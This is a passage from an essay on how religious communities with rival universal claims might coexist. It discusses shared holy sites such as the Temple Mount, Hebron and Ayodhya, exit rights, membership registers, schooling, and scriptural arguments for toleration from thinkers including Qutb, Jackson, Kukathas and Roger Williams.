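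Israel's chief rabbis made this easier by forbidding Jews to enter any part of the platform. Nobody knew exactly where the Temple's innermost room had been, and an impure visitor might step on the site. Here, unclear boundaries helped to keep the peace because they led to a complete ban. Hassner treats the ruling as a model of how religious leaders can calm such disputes. Kono (2017), in *Sacred Space Conflicts*, is less hopeful about working through religious arguments and would have the state judge claims by public reason, or reasons that citizens of any faith could accept. The rabbis' influence has proved limited. Most ultra-Orthodox rabbis still forbid entry, but many religious nationalists ignore them.

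The rules changed quickly in 2026. Israeli police began letting Jews bring in a single printed page of prayers in January, and some men carried full prayer books on 16 August, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Jewish men permitted to pray on Temple Mount with prayer books* (2026). Between those dates, thousands of Jews entered on Tisha B'Av, the fast that mourns the Temples. Led by the national security minister, Itamar Ben-Gvir, they performed rites in areas previously reserved for Muslims, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Thousands of Settlers Perform Banned Religious Rituals Across Al-Aqsa* (2026) describes. Jordan and the Palestinian Authority condemned a breach of the status quo, while Israeli officials spoke of religious freedom (i24NEWS, 2026).

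The Israeli journalist Sivan Tahel (2026) found that 1,678 Jews entered the Temple Mount compound on Yom Kippur, about 65 percent more than the year before, and that the police handed out prayer books. In a longer Hebrew report, *We Are the Sovereign, on the Temple Mount Too* (2026), she writes that all this happened without a cabinet decision or a vote in parliament, while Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that the status quo was unchanged. She cites testimony that Muslims are asked to stay away in the mornings. The scholar Eran Tzidkiyahu told her that the compound is now divided in practice, in both time and space.

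That division is still incomplete. The Russian-language site Israelinfo (2026) reported that in mid-November police opposed letting Jews enter on Saturdays, as Ben-Gvir wanted. Jews may enter only Sunday to Thursday, at set hours, and activists have asked Israel's High Court to end the Saturday ban. Between 22 and 26 November, 1,163 Israelis entered during two daily periods, according to Palestinian officials quoted by the Turkish agency Anadolu Ajansı (2026). Netanyahu's bloc fell eight seats short of a majority in the October election, so another government may change the rules again.

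Jews who want to pray there have a reasonable complaint, since the old rules let only one religion worship at a site that two hold sacred. A negotiated timetable might look much like the present one, but the Waqf and Jordan did not agree to these hours, and the state that sets them also claims the site. Tzidkiyahu warns that people in East Jerusalem, Jordan and the wider Arab world see every small change as part of a single process, and they have no way of knowing where it will stop.

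### The shrine at Hebron

Jews, Muslims and Christians revere a cave in Hebron, in the occupied West Bank, as the burial place of Abraham and his family. Jews call the site the Tomb of the Patriarchs, and Muslims call the building above the cave the Ibrahimi Mosque. Jews and Muslims used the building under a joint schedule until February 1994, when a Jewish settler, Baruch Goldstein, shot dead 29 Muslims at prayer there. An Israeli commission of inquiry recommended keeping Jewish and Muslim worshippers apart, and the army divided the building.

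Muslims now have the large hall with the monuments to Isaac and Rebecca, while Jews use the part nearer the monuments to Jacob and Leah. Each group has its own entrance. Each also gets the whole building to itself on ten days a year, mostly holy days. This is a limited form of the alternation in the invented example, and it lets both groups reach every part of the shrine. The partition has made another massacre harder, but many Muslims resent that the murder of Muslims led to their losing part of their mosque.

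Dividing the halls did not settle who could alter the building. A 1997 agreement gave the Palestinian municipality control of planning and construction throughout the city, including at the shrine. The two sides quarrelled for years over a proposed lift for disabled visitors. In June 2026 Israel took over these powers for the shrine and nearby settlers (Reuters, *Israel seizes Ibrahimi Mosque in West Bank*, The Express Tribune, 2026). The finance minister, Bezalel Smotrich, said the step would deepen "Israeli sovereignty", while the office of the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, called it a violation of international law. Israel's foreign ministry said the municipality had failed to cooperate and that the rest of the 1997 agreement stood.

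In Al-Monitor's *Israelis, Palestinians torn over sacred shrine in city of Hebron* (2026), a settler called the shrine a must-see for all humanity. For the Palestinian activist Issa Amro, it had become a symbol of Israel's expanding grip on the city. Amro objects to who controls the shrine, and an offer of visiting rights would not address this.

### Ayodhya

Many Hindus believe that the god Ram was born at a spot in Ayodhya, in northern India, where a mosque stood from the sixteenth century. After violence there in the 1850s, the British put up a railing, and Muslims prayed inside the mosque while Hindus worshipped in the outer courtyard. The arrangement lasted, with some trouble, until December 1949, when Hindus secretly placed idols of Ram under the central dome. Officials locked the gates, and Muslims could no longer pray there, though priests went on tending the idols. A judge had the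 gates opened to Hindu worshippers in 1986, and in December 1992 a crowd demolished the mosque. The riots that followed killed about 2,000 people, most of them Muslims.

In 2010 the Allahabad High Court tried to divide the 2.77-acre site. By two votes to one, the judges awarded a third each to a Hindu monastic order, a Muslim endowment board and the child-god Ram, whom Indian law treats as able to own property. None of the three had asked for a division, and all appealed. The Supreme Court suspended the division in 2011.

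In November 2019 five Supreme Court judges unanimously rejected the division, which they thought had no legal basis and would not bring lasting peace. They gave the entire site to a trust that would build a Hindu temple, and ordered the government to give the Muslim board five acres elsewhere in Ayodhya. They also held that it had been unlawful to place the idols there in 1949 and to demolish the mosque in 1992.

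The outcome fits Hassner's theory better than the other cases do. Both Hindu parties wanted the whole birthplace, and a new mosque on one third of the site would have stood beside a temple to Ram, where a crowd had torn down the old mosque. But the judges treated the mosque as replaceable, which many Muslims would dispute because they think a mosque remains a mosque even after it is demolished. The endowment board accepted the five acres, while other Muslim organisations objected. The temple opened in January 2024, before construction of the new mosque began.

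The judges acknowledged that Muslims had been wronged, but this differed from the concessions that worked in the experiments because it came from a court and the other side gave up nothing. The incentive is also a concern for anyone drafting a plan, because the side that broke the law got the site. A 1991 Indian law froze the religious character of other places of worship, but Hindu groups have continued to sue over mosques in other cities.

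### Terms for a shared site

*Shared use* suits groups that can tolerate one another's presence. A treaty should record who holds each part of the site and each object in it, even the lamps, on a given date, and state that repairs are not evidence of ownership. It should also let an outside engineer order urgent work when the parties disagree. But sharing fails if one group expects to get the whole site by waiting or by breaking the rules. A treaty can reduce that temptation by denying any benefit to a group that changes the site by force, which the Indian courts did not do.

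*Timed access* gives each group the whole place for part of the time. Muslim festivals move through the solar year and sometimes fall on Jewish holy days, so the schedule must settle these clashes years in advance. It must also prevent any one group from changing the hours alone, as Israel can in Jerusalem. Timed access does not help when believers think that outsiders defile a place simply by entering it. Saudi Arabia, for example, bars non-Muslims from Mecca altogether and would not accept a schedule that admitted them on certain days.

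*Custody without sovereignty* lets a religious body run a site while its ownership stays unresolved. The legal scholar Marshall Breger (2021) points out that sovereignty has not always been absolute. The Holy Roman Empire had many overlapping sovereignties, and states have agreed to suspend their claims in Antarctica to work there together. The comparison is encouraging, but Antarctica has no holy places. In a separate-community settlement, the central government could hold the land and appoint a trust to care for the shrine. This fails if the guards belong to one of the claimants. It may also fail with believers who think God has already given them the title, since they would see even a neutral owner as a trespasser.

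*Guaranteed pilgrimage* requires the least of the host, and it is enough for people who need to visit a place but not control it. Even a sealed community could admit pilgrims who keep to a marked route and promise not to preach. But the host can stop admitting them. In their 1949 armistice, Israel and Jordan agreed to arrange access to holy places, but Jordan kept Israeli Jews away from the Western Wall until it lost the Old City in 1967. The pilgrims' own government can also block visits. In 2019 India and Pakistan opened a corridor for Indian Sikhs to visit the shrine at Kartarpur, just inside Pakistan, without a visa. India closed its side in May 2025 when the two countries fought.

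A central government could run such a pilgrimage route and fine any community that blocked it, which would protect pilgrims better than a promise between hostile communities. None of these terms will satisfy two groups that each insist on having a site to themselves. A drafter can then give the site to one group or close it to both, but at least one group will probably reject the plan.

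## Handling laws and jurisdiction claimed over everyone

A believer who claims no holy sites outside her own community may still think that people in other communities are breaking God's law. She may mean only that some acts are wrong wherever people commit them, or also that her religious authorities are entitled to govern people outside her community. Almost everyone, religious or not, believes that some acts, such as torturing children, are wrong everywhere, and very few conclude that their own government should rule the world. A drafter who treats every universal moral claim as a claim to govern will mistake people who accept the settlement for its opponents.

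### Laws for people who never accepted them

In the encyclical *Evangelium Vitae* (1995), Pope John Paul II declared that deliberate abortion is always gravely wrong, basing this on natural law as well as scripture. Natural law here means a moral order that people can discover by reason, so it binds atheists as much as Catholics. John Paul addressed the letter to everyone of good will and wrote that no one is obliged in conscience to obey laws permitting abortion. But he claimed no power to repeal these laws, leaving that to citizens and legislators. He allowed legislators who could not overturn a permissive law to vote for a stricter one, as long as their complete opposition to abortion was publicly known.

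Irish voters separated the claim that a moral law applies everywhere from the claim to enforce it everywhere. In February 1992 a court in Dublin forbade a fourteen-year-old rape victim to travel to England for an abortion. The Supreme Court soon lifted the order because she was at risk of suicide. That November a mostly Catholic electorate added a right to travel to the constitution. Many of these voters presumably thought abortion was just as wrong in England, but they did not want Irish police to stop women from going there. The near-total ban at home stayed in force until voters repealed it in 2018.

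A Catholic community might find it harder to sign a treaty with its neighbours than to tolerate their laws, because by signing it would guarantee their right to permit abortion. Its members could argue that the treaty makes the best of a situation they cannot change, as a legislator does by voting for a stricter abortion law. But they could also argue that the two cases are quite different, because the legislator reduces the number of abortions and the community promises not to interfere with them.

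Judaism has a law for everyone but seeks few converts. The rabbis of the Talmud taught that God gave seven laws to all the descendants of Noah. These Noahide laws forbid idolatry, blasphemy, murder, theft, sexual offences such as incest and adultery, and eating flesh from a living animal, and they require every society to set up courts. A non-Jew who keeps them does not need to become a Jew. Maimonides remarks in his twelfth-century code (Sefaria, *Mishneh Torah, Kings and Wars.9*) that the human intellect tends to accept most of these commands anyway.

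My Jewish Learning quotes Maimonides's ruling that Moses commanded Jews, in God's name, to compel all people to accept the Noahide laws, though not the rest of the Torah. Other medieval authorities disputed his approach, including how he applied it to a story in Genesis. Shechem, the son of a local ruler, abducts and rapes Jacob's daughter Dinah, and two of her brothers then kill every man in his town. Maimonides thought the townsmen deserved to die because they knew what Shechem had done and had not put him on trial. Nachmanides, a Spanish rabbi of the next century, answered that it was not the place of Jacob's sons to punish them.

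Both rabbis thought that Shechem's act was wrong and that every town ought to have courts. On Maimonides's reading, though, a neighbour's failure to punish a crime can entitle outsiders to punish it themselves, and that argument could justify intervention across any border. For most of their later history, Jews had so little power over other peoples that the question hardly arose. When the Lubavitcher Rebbe, one of the names on Nozick's list, urged Jews in the 1980s to spread the Noahide laws, he meant them to use persuasion, and an open settlement would give his followers all the access they needed to do so.

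### Qutb's case against a Muslim island

Sayyid Qutb, an Egyptian writer and Muslim Brotherhood ideologue whom Nasser's government hanged in 1966, wanted Islamic law to govern the whole world. In *Milestones* (1964), he treats obeying a law as a form of worship. He cites a report in which Muhammad tells a Christian visitor that Christians had worshipped their priests by letting them decide what was lawful. Qutb concludes that people who live under man-made laws serve other people instead of God, and that Islam came to free all of humanity from this servitude. Preaching alone cannot free them, he argues, because the governments that keep them in servitude have armies.

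Qutb took the Qur'anic verse against compulsion in religion to protect private belief. He did not want to force anyone to become a Muslim, and he expected Christians and Jews to keep their faiths once they lived under God's law. But he saw Islam as a complete way of life that included a legal system, and he did not think the verse gave anyone a right to a different one.

He considered something close to a separate-community settlement. Islam's enemies, he wrote, might find it convenient to leave Muslims alone within their borders if Muslims left them alone. He answered that Muslims could not agree to this unless those enemies submitted to Islamic authority and paid the *jizya*, a tax that Muslim rulers levied on non-Muslims, as a guarantee that they would not obstruct preaching. Opening the borders to preachers would meet only part of this demand, because most islands would still govern themselves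 by human law.

Scholars have mostly associated Qutb with groups that fight their own rulers or a foreign occupier. In DIIS's *Ignorance or sovereignty*, the Danish researcher Saer El-Jaichi argues that Qutb's idea of God's sovereignty supports transnational jihad just as well.

Many Muslim scholars reject Qutb's conclusion. One of them, the American Sherman Jackson, uses classical Islamic law in *Jihad and the Modern World* to argue that Islam can accept permanent peace with non-Muslims. In seventh-century Arabia, a tribe was at war with every other tribe unless they had made a treaty. The Qur'an's commands to fight were a response to that situation, which lasted in one form or another through the Middle Ages. Most jurists of that period held that the Muslim community must send out an expedition at least once a year. Jackson cites an exception, the Spanish jurist Ibn Rushd the Elder (d.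 1126), who wrote that the duty lapses once the frontiers are secure. Jurists of every school accept that a ruling may change with the circumstances behind it. Jackson concludes that Muslims no longer have a duty to attack anyone, because the United Nations Charter made every state's territory inviolable. He names Rashid Rida, Abd al-Wahhab Khallaf and Wahba al-Zuhayli among the modern jurists who affirm coexistence.

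Jackson also answers Qutb's commentary on the Qur'an, which treats Jews and Christians as permanently hostile and concludes that Muslims must fight them permanently. Jackson cites verses that praise some Jews and Christians, including one about Christians' love for Muslims from a chapter that many commentators consider the last revealed. Qutb also insisted that Muslims need not adjust their law to changes made by non-Muslims, such as the founding of the United Nations. Jackson replies that Muhammad himself honoured pagan marriages and the months of truce that pagan Arabs had agreed on.

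This is a strong reply to the argument from hostility. But Qutb says in *Milestones* that it makes no difference whether the Muslim homeland is at peace or under threat, because people on a friendly island are still serving other people. To answer that, a Muslim has to deny that obeying a human law is worship. *Preachers, Not Judges*, published in 1977 under the name of the Brotherhood's former leader Hasan al-Hudaybi, partly does this by arguing that God left many worldly matters for people to regulate. Writers often present the book as the Brotherhood's refutation of Qutb, though *Between Preaching and Judging* (2024) says several common assumptions about it are mistaken. The Egyptian judge Ali Abd al-Raziq had gone much further in 1925, arguing that Muhammad founded a religion and not a state. The senior scholars of al-Azhar, the mosque and university in Cairo, expelled him from their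 ranks.

A drafter should therefore ask a Muslim group both whether it accepts borders and why. Jackson's reason depends on how the neighbours behave. He wrote when American officials were talking of invading Iraq, and he warned that such conduct weakens the peace his argument relies on. Yusuf al-Qaradawi, for decades one of the best-known Sunni scholars, had a different reason. The political theorist Nelly Lahoud explains that he thought Muslims could fulfil the duty of offensive jihad by keeping an army modern enough to deter attack. His followers could live beside non-Muslim islands indefinitely, but they might object to a treaty that replaced every community's army with a common one.

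### The abolitionists' refusal

The slaveholders of the American South asked that nobody interfere with how their communities lived. In 1854 Senator Stephen Douglas got Congress to let the settlers of Kansas and Nebraska decide whether to allow slavery, a policy he called popular sovereignty. A supporter of separate communities has to explain what was wrong with that policy.

Many abolitionists argued from scripture that slavery was a sin whatever the law of South Carolina said. They quoted Paul's words in Acts that God made all nations of one blood. Slaveholders also cited the Bible, in which Abraham owns slaves and Paul sends the slave Onesimus back to his master. American Baptists split in 1845 over whether a slaveholder could be a missionary. The British, whose antislavery movement was heavily evangelical, acted against slave traders far beyond British territory, where a treaty of non-interference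 would have protected them. A law of 1845 let the Royal Navy seize Brazilian slave ships, and in 1850 British warships pursued them into Brazilian harbours, shortly before Brazil banned the trade.

Enslaved people had not agreed to the rules they lived under and could not leave. Abraham Lincoln made this objection to Douglas in a speech at Peoria, Illinois, in 1854. He said that a white man who governs himself is practising self-government, but when he also governs another man, "that is despotism." The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required officials in free states to send runaways back. The abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison wanted the North to leave the Union partly because he thought slavery could not survive without this help. On his theory, letting people escape permanently across a border would have done much to end slavery without a war.

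Abolitionists also differ from persecutors in whether the people they want to rescue consent to their situation or try to leave it. The Inquisitor wants to rescue people from beliefs they hold willingly, while the abolitionist wants to free people who risked their lives to escape. Baccarini and Perhat (2021) note in *Living According to Conscience* that even Kukathas's archipelago forbids slavery and physical coercion.

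Qutb would have said that he too was an abolitionist, since he wanted to free people from servitude to other people. Unlike slaves, however, people who live under human laws in, say, Denmark can emigrate, and few leave to escape man-made legislation. Qutb could reply that they are too corrupted to notice their servitude, as Augustine said of the man delirious with fever, but anyone can say that about anyone. A would-be liberator who wants to cross a border should have to show that the people he means to free want to be freed, or would say so if it were safe to speak. The condition about safety is needed because masters also claimed that their slaves were content.

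This rule is neutral about which god people worship, but not about whose consent counts. A Catholic can point out that an unborn child has agreed to nothing and cannot leave, and a Jain can say the same of a calf in a slaughterhouse. A drafter can't let each community decide who counts, because that is what the slaveholders did. In *Dred Scott* (1857), the United States Supreme Court held that Black Americans could not be citizens, and its chief justice wrote that the founders had regarded them as having no rights that white men were bound to respect.

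Whoever drafts the settlement has to say openly whom it protects. Protecting every human being from birth is probably the broadest protection that communities with different religions would agree to. Catholics would be right to say that this is not neutral, because it excludes the unborn. A believer like Calvin, who wanted the law to defend God's honour, would object that it leaves out God, who has been wronged most.

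### Withdrawing from a society or governing it

Christians who agree about God's law may still disagree about whether to live apart under it. In *The Benedict Option* (2017), the American journalist Rod Dreher, a convert to Eastern Orthodoxy, told conservative Christians that they had lost the culture war. He urged them to put their energy into close-knit congregations, Christian schools and more disciplined prayer, on the model of the sixth-century monk Benedict of Nursia. He did not tell them to withdraw completely from society or politics, since they would still have to defend their religious liberty. Even so, a community sealed off from the rest of society would suit many of his readers very well.

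The Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule thinks this kind of strategy is a mistake. Vermeule, a Catholic, is associated with integralism. Integralists believe that government should direct people towards their ultimate good and, because that good is spiritual, should be subordinate to the Church. In *Integration from Within* (2018), a review of a book by the political theorist Patrick Deneen, he doubted that a liberal state would leave illiberal local communities alone. He proposed that Christians enter the state's institutions and turn them to better ends, using Joseph, Esther and Daniel, who served foreign kings, as models.

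A separate-community settlement addresses the integralist's practical worry, since outsiders could not threaten Catholic schools if a common army guarded every border. It does not satisfy the integralist principle, under which a government that leads only the already convinced to their true good has abandoned everyone else. A drafter could ask an integralist whether he would still want to govern his neighbours if they could never interfere with him. If he says no, he and Dreher could live in the same separate community.

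Some integralists accept that the Church may penalize only baptized people. This exempts Jews, Muslims and atheists, provided that everyone agrees who belongs to which religion.

### Two communities that claim the same child

In June 1858 police in Bologna, which then belonged to the Papal States, took six-year-old Edgardo Mortara from his Jewish parents. A Catholic servant had told people that she had secretly baptised him as a baby, when she thought he was dying. Church law generally forbade baptising Jewish children against their parents' wishes, much as Aquinas had taught. But it treated such a baptism as valid once performed, and the law of the Papal States did not allow Jews to bring up a Christian. Pope Pius IX refused to return Edgardo, despite protests from several governments. His parents could have recovered him by becoming Catholics, but they refused. He grew up in the Church's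 care, became a priest, spoke of the pope with gratitude and died in Belgium in 1940.

The pope considered the boy already a member of his own community. He thought he was protecting the boy from people who would lead him out of it, not imposing on another community. Some Catholics still defend the decision, as the Dominican theologian Romanus Cessario did in the magazine *First Things* in 2018. Other Catholics were appalled by his defense.

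A treaty that lets each community govern its own members would not have helped the Mortaras, because it doesn't settle who decides which community a person belongs to. Religions have their own membership rules, and these overlap. Traditional Jewish law counts the child of a Jewish mother as a Jew, while Islamic law counts the child of a Muslim father as a Muslim. If a boy has a Jewish mother, a Muslim father and a Catholic nurse who baptizes him as an infant, all three communities may claim him.

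The solution is a civil register that no religion controls. Parents would register young children in a community, adults would register themselves, and officials could not act on any other claim of membership. A church could still consider a secretly baptised boy a Christian and pray for him, but it could not use the police to enforce that claim. Israel's Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in 1962 in the case of Oswald Rufeisen, a Jewish-born Carmelite monk who applied to immigrate as a Jew. The judges accepted that he remained a Jew under rabbinic law, but refused his application because "Jew" in the immigration statute had its ordinary meaning, which did not include a Catholic monk.

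The register also has to cover people whose community expels them. In 1995 a Cairo court declared the Qur'an scholar Nasr Abu Zayd an apostate because of his writings, although he insisted he was a Muslim. It then dissolved his marriage, on the ground that a Muslim woman cannot have a non-Muslim husband. He and his wife moved to the Netherlands. A community should be free to say that someone no longer belongs to it, but not to end his marriage when his wife wants to stay married.

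### Leaving the faith

All four Sunni schools of law traditionally prescribed death for a sane adult man who left Islam and would not return, though the Hanafi school imprisoned women instead. Medieval Christian rulers burned relapsed heretics. Both practices violate a right to exit. Some modern Muslim scholars, including the Iraqi jurist Taha Jabir al-Alwani, argue that the early penalty was for treason, at a time when leaving the religion usually meant joining its enemies. Their argument resembles Jackson's. But a scholar may accept the borders of neighbouring communities and still deny members of his own the right to leave permanently. Al-Qaradawi, for example, was content with a deterrent army but defended the death penalty for apostates who publicly turn against Islam.

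Most communities that discourage leaving use gentler means. The Amish shun former members, and the Hutterites, who hold all property in common, give departing members no share of it. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada decided the case of several Hutterites in Manitoba whose colony had expelled them after they joined another church. They wanted a share of the farm they had worked on all their lives. The majority held that they had no claim because they had agreed to the colony's rules. One judge dissented, arguing that freedom of religion includes the freedom to change one's religion, and that the rules made this practically impossible.

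The majority respected the terms on which the colonists had joined, but a drafter could improve on the result without breaking up the farm. The central government could tax every community a little and give a year's living expenses to anyone who leaves. A parent who leaves may lose her children to the parent who stays, so a court outside both communities should decide custody. The community could still refuse to speak to her again, since shunning, though cruel, is not force.

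Baccarini and Perhat think that even a generous allowance may come too late. Kukathas describes a woman called Fatima who lives as a wife and mother in her village and does not want to live anywhere else. He considers her free, even if she has no idea that she could leave, because nobody would stop her. Baccarini and Perhat ask what he would say about Meliha, who lives the same life and finds it unjust, but believes that there is no other. Nobody would stop her either. If she then learned that women live differently elsewhere, she might die on the journey, and if she survived, she would have no skills to live by, because her community deliberately never taught her any. She could not live by her conscience whether she stayed or left.

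Their last example is Meghan, a judge who convicts a defendant because an intelligence agency has hidden some of the evidence from her. She follows her honest judgment, but in their view the agency's conscience prevails over hers. They suggest the contented Fatima may be in a similar position. They conclude that freedom of conscience requires true information, the ability to weigh it, and a decent life to go to.

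Kukathas had answered part of this in *The Liberal Archipelago*. He argues that every choice means giving something up, and that an employer who raises a worker's wages makes it more expensive for her to resign but does not wrong her. He also argues that respect for conscience must extend to people whose consciences reject freedom of conscience, such as elders who sincerely believe that a dissenter is lost. When the two sides cannot agree, he would separate them. Baccarini and Perhat reply that elders who keep Meliha ignorant are doing more than living by their own consciences, because they are deciding how far she may live by hers.

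They then ask Kukathas why, if conscience entitles a group to restrain its own members, a strong enough group may not also stop its neighbours from sinning. He would probably appeal to peace and to his fear of a strong central power. These are good reasons, but not reasons of conscience, and they will not persuade a universalist who expects to win.

Meliha's case is persuasive, and a settlement that ignored it would leave women like her worse off than the Hutterites with no farm. Meghan's is harder to use, because every upbringing leaves something out, and an official would have to decide which omissions amount to tampering with the evidence. Norton (2003), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, sets a more practical standard. He defends a group's right to be illiberal, but in a modern Western country he would require that everyone get an education and that people who leave have another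 way to support themselves. Kukathas had given the example of a Muslim fisherman in Malaysia who is happy with his family, his skills and his religion, and who may have an interest in never hearing them challenged. That is plausible for the fisherman, who has already made his life, but less plausible for his daughter, who is still making hers.

### Teaching other people's children

Many religious parents think God has commanded them to pass on their faith. Deuteronomy tells the Israelites to teach God's words diligently to their children, and a Catholic who marries a non-Catholic must promise to do all she can to raise the children as Catholics. To such parents, a compulsory class like Alexander's means handing a child to a stranger who will present their faith as one option among many.

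Courts have disagreed about how much this harms them. In 1987 an American appeals court ruled that a Tennessee school was not making the children of fundamentalist parents accept other beliefs by having them read about those beliefs. But in *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the United States Supreme Court held that Muslim and Christian parents in Maryland could withdraw their children from lessons using storybooks with gay and transgender characters while their lawsuit continued.

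Governments also find it hard to write a neutral syllabus. Norway intended its compulsory school subject on Christianity and other worldviews to be neutral, but in 2007 the European Court of Human Rights ruled, by nine votes to eight, that it favoured Christianity too heavily given the limited exemptions it offered. Quebec told a Jesuit high school to teach even Catholicism from a neutral standpoint, but in 2015 Canada's Supreme Court let the school teach Catholicism as believers understand it, while expecting it to teach other religions objectively. The court's approach would be a better model for an archipelago than a visiting teacher, at least for a religious community willing to describe other religions fairly.

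Other communities may find it easier to agree on what a child must know than on who should teach her. Every child could take a test, perhaps at fourteen, to show that she can read, write and calculate in a language spoken on other islands. The exit office could then meet her alone once, before she becomes an adult, and tell her what help it offers. The community would choose the teachers and the books. Parents with a duty to pass on their faith could still do so, but they could not rely on a child's ignorance to keep her in it.

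Baccarini and Perhat would want more, because a girl can learn to read without learning to question what she reads. They criticise a similar compromise by the political philosopher Michael Otsuka, who would let illiberal communities govern themselves if they educated their children well enough to choose and to leave. Otsuka admits that this could threaten such communities' survival. Their leaders would then have a strong reason to stop complying, so a central state would have to force them to comply, and Baccarini and Perhat ask how that would differ from an ordinary, diverse liberal state. The difference would be smaller than supporters of archipelagos might like, but a government that may enforce only one test and one meeting has much less power than a ministry of education.

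### What everyone could be asked to obey

The philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that to survive, any society needs some rules against violence, some form of property and some way of holding people to promises. This is because people are easily hurt, roughly equal in strength, limited in their goodwill and short of resources, whatever they believe about God. A drafter can therefore start from these rules without favouring any religion. But Hart recognised that a society can survive while denying these protections to some of its people, citing slave societies as an example. A rule against slavery therefore needs the further premise that everyone counts.

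Baccarini and Perhat borrow another starting point from the political theorist Brian Barry, who noticed that people everywhere use much the same things to hurt their enemies, including pain, confinement, hunger and mutilation. He took this as evidence that these things are bad in any culture. When vaccination ended smallpox in India, some critics of Western thinking regretted that the goddess who protected people from it had lost her purpose, but Barry observed that her worshippers had prayed to her because they wanted to be healthy. He is surely right that pain, hunger and the like are bad for people. But he lists punishment among the purposes for which people inflict them, and people who flog an adulterer know that it hurts and think he deserves it.

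A common law for coexisting communities has to require less religious agreement than the Noahide laws do. The Noahide laws ban murder and theft and require courts, but they also ban idolatry, which on many rabbinic readings would close every Hindu temple. *Towards a Jewish Theology of Non-Jews* argues that the laws were never just a minimal or intuitive code and that they required non-Jews to accept basic parts of the Jewish worldview.

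| Common rule | Who would reject it |
|---|---|
| No community may kill, enslave or mutilate anyone, including its own members | Communities whose religious law prescribes execution or amputation, or that cut girls' genitals |
| No community may use force outside its borders or punish outsiders under its religious law | Followers of Qutb, and anyone who would enforce the Noahide laws as Maimonides ruled |
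| Any adult may leave, and the community may respond only by ending its relations with her | Communities that punish apostasy, and some that depend on members having nowhere to go |
| A civil register decides who belongs to which community | Churches that would act on a baptism against the parents' wishes |
| Every child learns to read, hears about the exit office and gets life-saving medical care | Groups that refuse schooling or blood transfusions, and Kukathas, who would leave these decisions to parents |

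Kukathas would object to the first rule on narrower grounds. He thinks genital cutting is horrible, but he accepts that it could continue in his archipelago rather than let a state forbid it. That is too much to accept, because the girl has not yet joined any community, and a later right to leave will not undo what her parents have done.

A further rule might win over some communities with harsh religious laws. Anyone convicted of an act that is not a crime on most other islands, such as blasphemy, adultery or leaving the faith, but not murder, could choose permanent exile instead of punishment. The community would be rid of the offender and could still teach that he deserved worse. A group that punishes mainly to protect its other members might accept this, because an exile can no longer lead them astray. Aquinas might have been tempted, at least where the heretic was a danger to others.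 Calvin would have refused, because exile does nothing for God's honour.

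## Finding a religion's own reasons to accept coexistence

A community that agrees to exile heretics instead of executing them may have taken the best terms it could get. Its leaders may also believe that their own faith requires them to leave other people alone. Such principled acceptance rests on reasons within a group's own beliefs and holds even if the balance of power changes. A drafter would much rather have this than a bargain, but she can't supply the reasons herself, because they have to come from texts and teachers that the believers already trust.

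The philosopher John Rawls used the term "conjecture" for an outsider's attempt to show believers, by arguing from premises he openly does not share, that they have their own reasons to support a political arrangement. When several traditions support the same terms for different reasons, they form what Rawls called an overlapping consensus. Those reasons need not be liberal. Mahoney, in *Liberalism and Toleration*, contrasts toleration based on liberty with the Ottoman kind, in which the state let Christian communities run their own family law in return for loyalty and a lower status. A believer who leaves heretics to God's judgement may care little for liberty, but she would still have a reason to tolerate them if she ruled the empire.

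Believers need more than a single verse in favor of coexistence. Forst writes that people have to do complex work on their own convictions before they become tolerant, and much of that work consists of answering the verses that count against coexistence. Four lines of argument have done this best in Christianity and Islam.

### Faith that nobody can force

In the Qur'an, God says that there is no compulsion in religion, since truth now stands out clearly from error (2:256). He also tells Muhammad that everyone on earth would have believed if God had willed it, and asks whether Muhammad would compel them to believe (10:99). An early report connects the first verse with a dispute over children. Some women of Medina whose babies kept dying had vowed to raise any child who survived as a Jew. When Muhammad expelled a Jewish tribe from the city, the children's Muslim relatives wanted to stop them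 from leaving with the tribe, and the verse forbade the relatives to use force. If the report is accurate, the verse settled a case similar to Edgardo Mortara's, but with the opposite result.

Jurists disagreed about how widely the verse on compulsion applied. Some thought that later commands to fight had cancelled it, some that it protected only non-Muslims who paid the *jizya*, and others that it covered everyone. Classical law gave Jews and Christians under Muslim rule a protected status called *dhimma*, which Melbourne Asia Review's *Rethinking minority rights in Muslim thought* traces to the Qur'an's recognition of them as People of the Book. Under this status they kept their religion but lost their independence. A Muslim could therefore obey the verse and still want Islamic rule over every island, as Qutb did.

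Catholics have an equally old principle that nobody can be forced to believe, though Aquinas held it while wanting heretics put to death. In *Dignitatis Humanae* (1965), a declaration on religious freedom, the bishops of the Second Vatican Council went further. They wrote that faith is by its nature a free act, but they based the right to religious freedom on human dignity, so even people who neglect their duty to seek the truth keep that right. Under this argument, force would be wrong even if it could indirectly lead people to believe, as Jonathan Proast claimed.

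### Many communities by God's will

Some believers go further and think that God wants there to be several communities. In the Qur'an (5:48), God says he has given each community a law and a way. He says he could have made them one community but wanted to test them through what he gave them. He tells them to compete in good works, and promises to explain their differences when they return to him.

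Many classical commentators read the verse more narrowly. They took the different laws to be those of Moses, Jesus and Muhammad, and held that Muhammad's law replaced the other two. Earlier in the same verse, God tells Muhammad to judge between people by what God has revealed, and a follower of Qutb could quote that part.

It also matters whether God intends religious diversity or only permits it. Someone who thinks God permits false religion as he permits disease may feel free to fight it. In February 2019 Pope Francis and Ahmad al-Tayyeb, the Grand Imam of al-Azhar, signed a joint statement in Abu Dhabi calling the diversity of religions "willed by God in His wisdom". Some Catholics objected that God cannot want people to believe falsehoods. One of them, Bishop Athanasius Schneider, said Francis had told him he could read the phrase as referring to God's permissive will. That reading removes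 the doctrinal difficulty, but it also makes the statement lose most of its usefulness to a drafter.

### Weeds left for the harvest

In a parable in Matthew's Gospel, an enemy sows weeds, traditionally called tares, in a farmer's wheat. His servants offer to pull them up, but the farmer tells them to let both grow until the harvest, because weeding now might uproot the wheat too. Jesus explains that the field is the world, the harvest is the end of the age and the reapers are angels.

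Roger Williams made the parable of the wheat and the weeds central to *The Bloudy Tenent of Persecution* (1644). His opponent, John Cotton, took the weeds to be hypocrites inside the church, whom nobody can reliably tell from true believers. Williams answered that the servants in the parable had recognised the weeds without difficulty, so the weeds must stand for people who openly practise a false religion. He argued that Christ said to leave them in the world, not in the church. A church could therefore expel them, but a magistrate had to let them live in peace.

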